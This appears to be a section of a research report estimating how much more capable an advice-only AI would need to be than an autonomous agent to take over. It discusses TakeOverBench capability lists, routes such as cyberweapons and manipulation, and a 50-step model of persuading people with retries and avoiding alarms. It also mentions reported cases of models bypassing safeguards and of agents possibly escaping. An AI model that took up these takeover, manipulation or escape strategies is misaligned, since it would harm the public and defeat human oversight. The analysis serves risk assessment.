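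Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its newer Mythos 5.1 as still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" at AI research. In internal use, Anthropic caught the model bypassing safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and found that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

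OpenAI took longer than AISI to respond. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Agents that aimed to escape and could run elsewhere would have had several days to do so.

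## How the gap could be estimated

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the gap. Genewein and colleagues think that very high cognitive ability is possible in theory without agency, but they don't say how much more of it an AI confined to text would need than an agent would. The closest published figures cover only agents.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged the risk of takeover by how close AI was to two capabilities that would come before takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was getting and keeping the money and computers it needs to run on its own, and avoiding shutdown. METR thought agents with a time horizon of 20 hours would still fall short of both.

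Neither development applies easily to an adviser, an AI that only answers questions. An adviser can't rent its own servers. It may also be unable to speed up researchers tenfold, because METR expects that checking AI-written code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write it. METR did not assess persuasion, the ability an adviser would rely on most. The gap therefore can't be calculated yet, because there is a rough estimate of the capability an agent would need but none for an adviser.

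### Checklists of capabilities

In January 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory launched the website TakeOverBench. It tracks benchmark scores for the dangerous capabilities named in a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and links them to four takeover scenarios. One could try to estimate the gap by crossing off the list of capabilities whatever an adviser can't do. The descriptions below follow TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, and the last column is inferred from them.

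| Capability | What it includes | Does it need direct action? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't | No |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence among many people and groups | No |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and telling tests from real use | No |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them | No, if people report what happened |
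| Weapons acquisition | Designing chemical or biological weapons and explaining how to make them | No, but somebody has to make the weapon |
| Cyber-offence | Finding flaws, writing attack code and operating undetected inside a network | Partly |
| AI development | Building AI systems, or making the people who build them more productive | Partly |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its environment, earning money and renting computers | Yes |

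Only self-proliferation clearly requires the power to act, but TakeOverBench lists it, along with cyber-offence, as a requirement for its persuasion scenario. Taken literally, this means an adviser could not complete the scenario, however persuasive it was. The requirement looks too strict, because an AI whose users want to keep it running has less need to copy itself. In another scenario, AI systems that already hold powerful positions take over by colluding. That scenario requires only planning, situational awareness and political strategy, all of which an adviser can have, so a checklist would give a gap of zero.

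Neither answer is believable, because a checklist records abilities and the gap comes from a difference in access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that for a dangerous system to cause harm, people must also deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating an agent's technical abilities separately from the autonomy it is allowed, but somebody would still have to find out how much extra ability makes up for being allowed less autonomy.

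It is also unclear what score should count as dangerous. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* says that nobody knows where the red lines are or, in some cases, how to measure them. The website at first counted a time horizon of eight hours as 100% on planning. A commenter from METR objected that eight hours was not enough for takeover and that METR's "working lower bound" was 40 hours. A further comment said that this phrase was perhaps too strong and that the figure was an initial guess at a warning level for the two developments METR watches for. It added that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week of work. The website switched to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% on the new scale and would have scored 60% on the old one.

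The measurements that matter most for an adviser are among the weakest. TakeOverBench measures persuasion with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a chosen word. Its top listed score, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 13 months old. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that evaluators of hacking ability are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

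Even with perfect scores, TakeOverBench would not give a takeover threshold as this report defines it. Its page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims only that such takeovers become possible once AI has the listed capabilities. It doesn't give a chance of success, so there is no T(advice, p) to compare with T(agent, p).

### Working through separate routes

A more detailed method assesses one route to power at a time, as Sotala did. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale lists routes such as drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, cyberweapons, social engineering and the capture of industry. For each route, pimpale plans to ask how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long it takes and how others could counter it.

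These questions are about people or countries that control a powerful AI. To compare an adviser with an agent, one would also ask who has to carry out each step. On the question about materials, pimpale notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a biological weapon needs a laboratory. The gap should therefore be larger for cyberweapons, since an agent without laboratory robots would need helpers to make a biological weapon, just as an adviser would.

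An agent that needs a few hours of freedom might finish before anyone notices, while an adviser has to wait for people to read, decide and act, which could stretch the same plan over weeks. Pimpale also distinguishes capabilities that work as open threats, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. Secrecy is harder for an adviser because anyone who helps might reveal the plan.

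Since the easiest route sets each threshold, the estimate depends on how complete the list of routes is. If the list omits an easy route that only an agent can use, the estimated gap will be too small. If it omits an easy way to persuade people, the estimate of the adviser's threshold will be too high and the estimated gap may be too large. Pimpale lists "unknown unknowns" as a separate entry, which acknowledges the problem but gives an estimator nothing to calculate with. Pimpale also argues that people have probably already thought of the first dangerous technologies, because those are easier to develop. H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built one.

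### Giving an agent and a person the same job

For harmless work, researchers could measure the gap directly by comparing agents working alone with people who do the same job with advice from the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how developers can change how much an agent involves its user while keeping its model, tools and surroundings fixed. An experiment on the gap would also have the people getting advice use the tools themselves.

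A third group, of people working without AI, would show how much of the advised group's success came from the people themselves. Without a fourth group, of agents that can ask a person for help, the gap could appear negative just because the adviser had human help and the agent didn't.

To estimate the gap, researchers need to test a series of models. Testing one model shows how far its success rate falls without tools, as in the comparisons of exam scores, but not how much more capability would restore that rate. Suppose agents complete a job 60% of the time once their time horizon reaches two hours, and people advised by a model match that rate only once the model's horizon reaches eight hours. At a 60% success rate, the gap for that job is a factor of four in time horizon, or two doublings.

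The choice of tasks would affect the result. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person's help is likely to matter more on such tasks than on a programming problem that a computer can mark, so an experiment that used only programming problems would tend to exaggerate the gap.

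The larger weakness is that everybody in such an experiment wants the job done, while a takeover plan has to work on people who might object. Researchers could come closer to those conditions by having participants run a simulated company for real prize money, with an adviser that secretly tries to move the company's funds. Some participants could earn a bonus for catching it. This would show how often people refuse a suspicious request, whether they give in when the adviser tries again, and whether they warn each other. It wouldn't show what people do when their country is at stake.

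### Asking experts

Researchers could also estimate the gap by surveying experts, though none seem to have done so. Existing forecasts are mostly about dates. After METR reported in November 2026 on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, many forecasters revised theirs, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected several in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. That forecast depends on both how capable Christiano thinks an AI would have to be and how quickly he thinks AI will improve, so the capability threshold can't be inferred from it.

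A better survey would ask experts to suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of taking over the world within a year. They would then estimate the same model's chance if it could only answer questions, and how many more doublings of its time horizon would bring that chance back to 10%. Experts could do this even if they disagreed about how capable the agent would have to be to reach 10%. The survey would also have to specify who reads the model's answers and what defences exist, or respondents would assume different conditions.

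Experts might still be badly wrong. Those who forecast the laboratory trial with biology novices expected AI to help far more than it did. In the other direction, Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Both forecasts could be checked against later measurements, but forecasters who estimated the gap would get no such correction.

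### A plan with 50 human steps

In this illustration, which uses invented inputs, an adviser has a plan with 50 steps, each of which needs a person to do something. Each person complies with probability p, independently of the others, and a single refusal ends the plan. The chance of success is p⁵⁰, which is 8% if p is 95% and 61% if p is 99%. For even odds, p has to be about 98.6%.

An adviser can often try again after a refusal, with a better argument or a different person. This matters because few advisers get 98.6% of people to do anything. At 80% compliance, with one attempt at each step, the plan would succeed about once in 70,000 times. With up to three attempts at each step, the chance of completing a step rises from 80% to 99.2%, and the whole plan succeeds 67% of the time.

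Refusals can also raise the alarm. Let a be the chance that a refusal ends the whole attempt, perhaps because the person reports it. The chance of completing a step within three tries is then

s = p(1 + r + r²), where r = (1 − p)(1 − a)

and the plan succeeds with probability s⁵⁰. Here r is the chance that a person refuses and nothing else happens, so the adviser can try again. With p still at 80%, a 5% chance of alarm cuts the plan's success from 67% to 38%. A 20% chance of alarm cuts it to 7%.

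So an adviser that persuades the same share of people could have anywhere from a negligible to a good chance of success. Persuasiveness still matters, because raising p from 80% to 95% when the chance of alarm is 5% would raise the plan's chance of success from 38% to 87%. But an experiment that measured only p would leave out most of what decides the outcome.

To estimate the gap, we need an agent for comparison. Suppose the agent can do 45 of the steps itself without failing and needs people for the other five. The table shows the compliance each would need for even odds.

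| Rule | Adviser, 50 human steps | Agent, 5 human steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 98.6% | 87.1% |
| Three tries, no alarm | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Three tries, 5% chance of alarm per refusal | 83.4% | 52.7% |

The difference in compliance is about 12 percentage points in the first row, 27 in the second and 31 in the third. To convert these into differences in model capability, we have to know how much more often people comply as models improve. Suppose that each doubling of a model's time horizon halves the share of people who refuse. In the first row, refusals have to fall from 12.9% to 1.4%, which takes 3.2 doublings. The second row takes 1.1 doublings and the third takes 1.5.

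Measuring the gap in doublings instead of compliance reverses the order, even though the adviser, agent and plan are the same. The case where the adviser gets only one try goes from having the smallest gap to having the largest.

The assumption that refusals halve with each doubling also favors the adviser, given the evidence that people defer only slightly more to a better-informed source. If each doubling cut refusals by a tenth, the adviser in the first row would need 21 doublings instead of three.

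### Turning a gap into time

Dividing the gap by the rate at which models improve gives the delay between dangerous agents and dangerous advisers.

On METR's chart, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months. At that rate, a gap of three doublings would last a year. At METR's faster estimate for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would last about nine months. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its tasks and testing software. That change would shorten three doublings from about 16 months to 13.

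ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change a gap expressed as a ratio. But if horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times could shift the date when either threshold is reached by nearly five months.

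A stronger reason to distrust the conversion is that long time horizons are hard to measure. On its 2026 tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If an agent became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's initial guess at a warning level, an adviser that needed three more doublings would become dangerous at 320 hours, or eight working weeks. In November METR added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

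Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not be an equal step in capability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose more or less steadily. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. To interpret a gap of three doublings, we need to know the horizon at which it starts.

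Progress on real work may be slower than on benchmarks. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, by a growing margin. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled from 23% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

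As a rough check, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months. If one doubling took the full seven months, a gap of three doublings would last 21 months rather than 12. Naam finds that progress at an 80% success rate was much slower than the forecasts implied. The delay before plans work reliably is therefore probably longer than the delay before an attempt might first succeed.

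On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gained about 15 points a year from 2024, so a 15-point gap would last about a year. That rate may be out of date, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so older and newer scores may not be strictly comparable.

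METR's study of Anthropic suggests a larger change. METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the index the company uses (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the whole frontier had been improving by 15 points a year and sped up by the same factor, a 15-point gap would last a little over six months. METR called its estimate very uncertain, partly because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

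If AI research continues to speed up, AI will cross the same gap in capability in less time. A country that planned on a year between the first dangerous agents and the first dangerous advisers might have only six months.

### Why an estimate would remain uncertain

Better data would narrow some of these ranges, but the lack of an agreed scale is a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like degrees Celsius, where each extra unit always represents the same increase. A higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. If the task is making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters enormously, while later gains matter less. Researchers can therefore rank models more confidently than they can measure the distance between them. They might conclude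 that an AI would need to be more capable to be dangerous as an adviser than as an agent, but be less sure how much more capable.

Researchers also can't safely test a full takeover, as engineers can load a model bridge until it breaks, because a successful takeover would leave nobody to record the result. They have to test parts of the problem and assume that the parts fit together as expected. Simulations help only if the people in them behave as they would in reality, and the AI might behave differently if it recognised the simulation.

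The 50-step calculation also assumed that each person decides independently, but people's decisions are linked because they read the same news and work for the same organisations. Suppose the public is equally likely to trust AI advice or be wary of it, and that 99% of people comply with each step if the public is trusting and 91% if it is wary. Average compliance is still 95%, but with one try per step the plan succeeds about 31% of the time instead of 8%, almost always when the public is trusting. Such links may therefore lower the capability an adviser needs for a modest chance of success. They can also make a high chance impossible. If there is a 15% chance that a scandal has stopped people from following AI advice at all, no adviser can have more than an 85% chance of success, however capable it is.

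Defences also change, partly because of AI. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. Software companies might respond by delivering patches within hours, which would hinder agents more than advisers. A few frauds might make people warier of AI advice, which would hinder advisers more. Researchers would have to re-estimate the gap after every such change.
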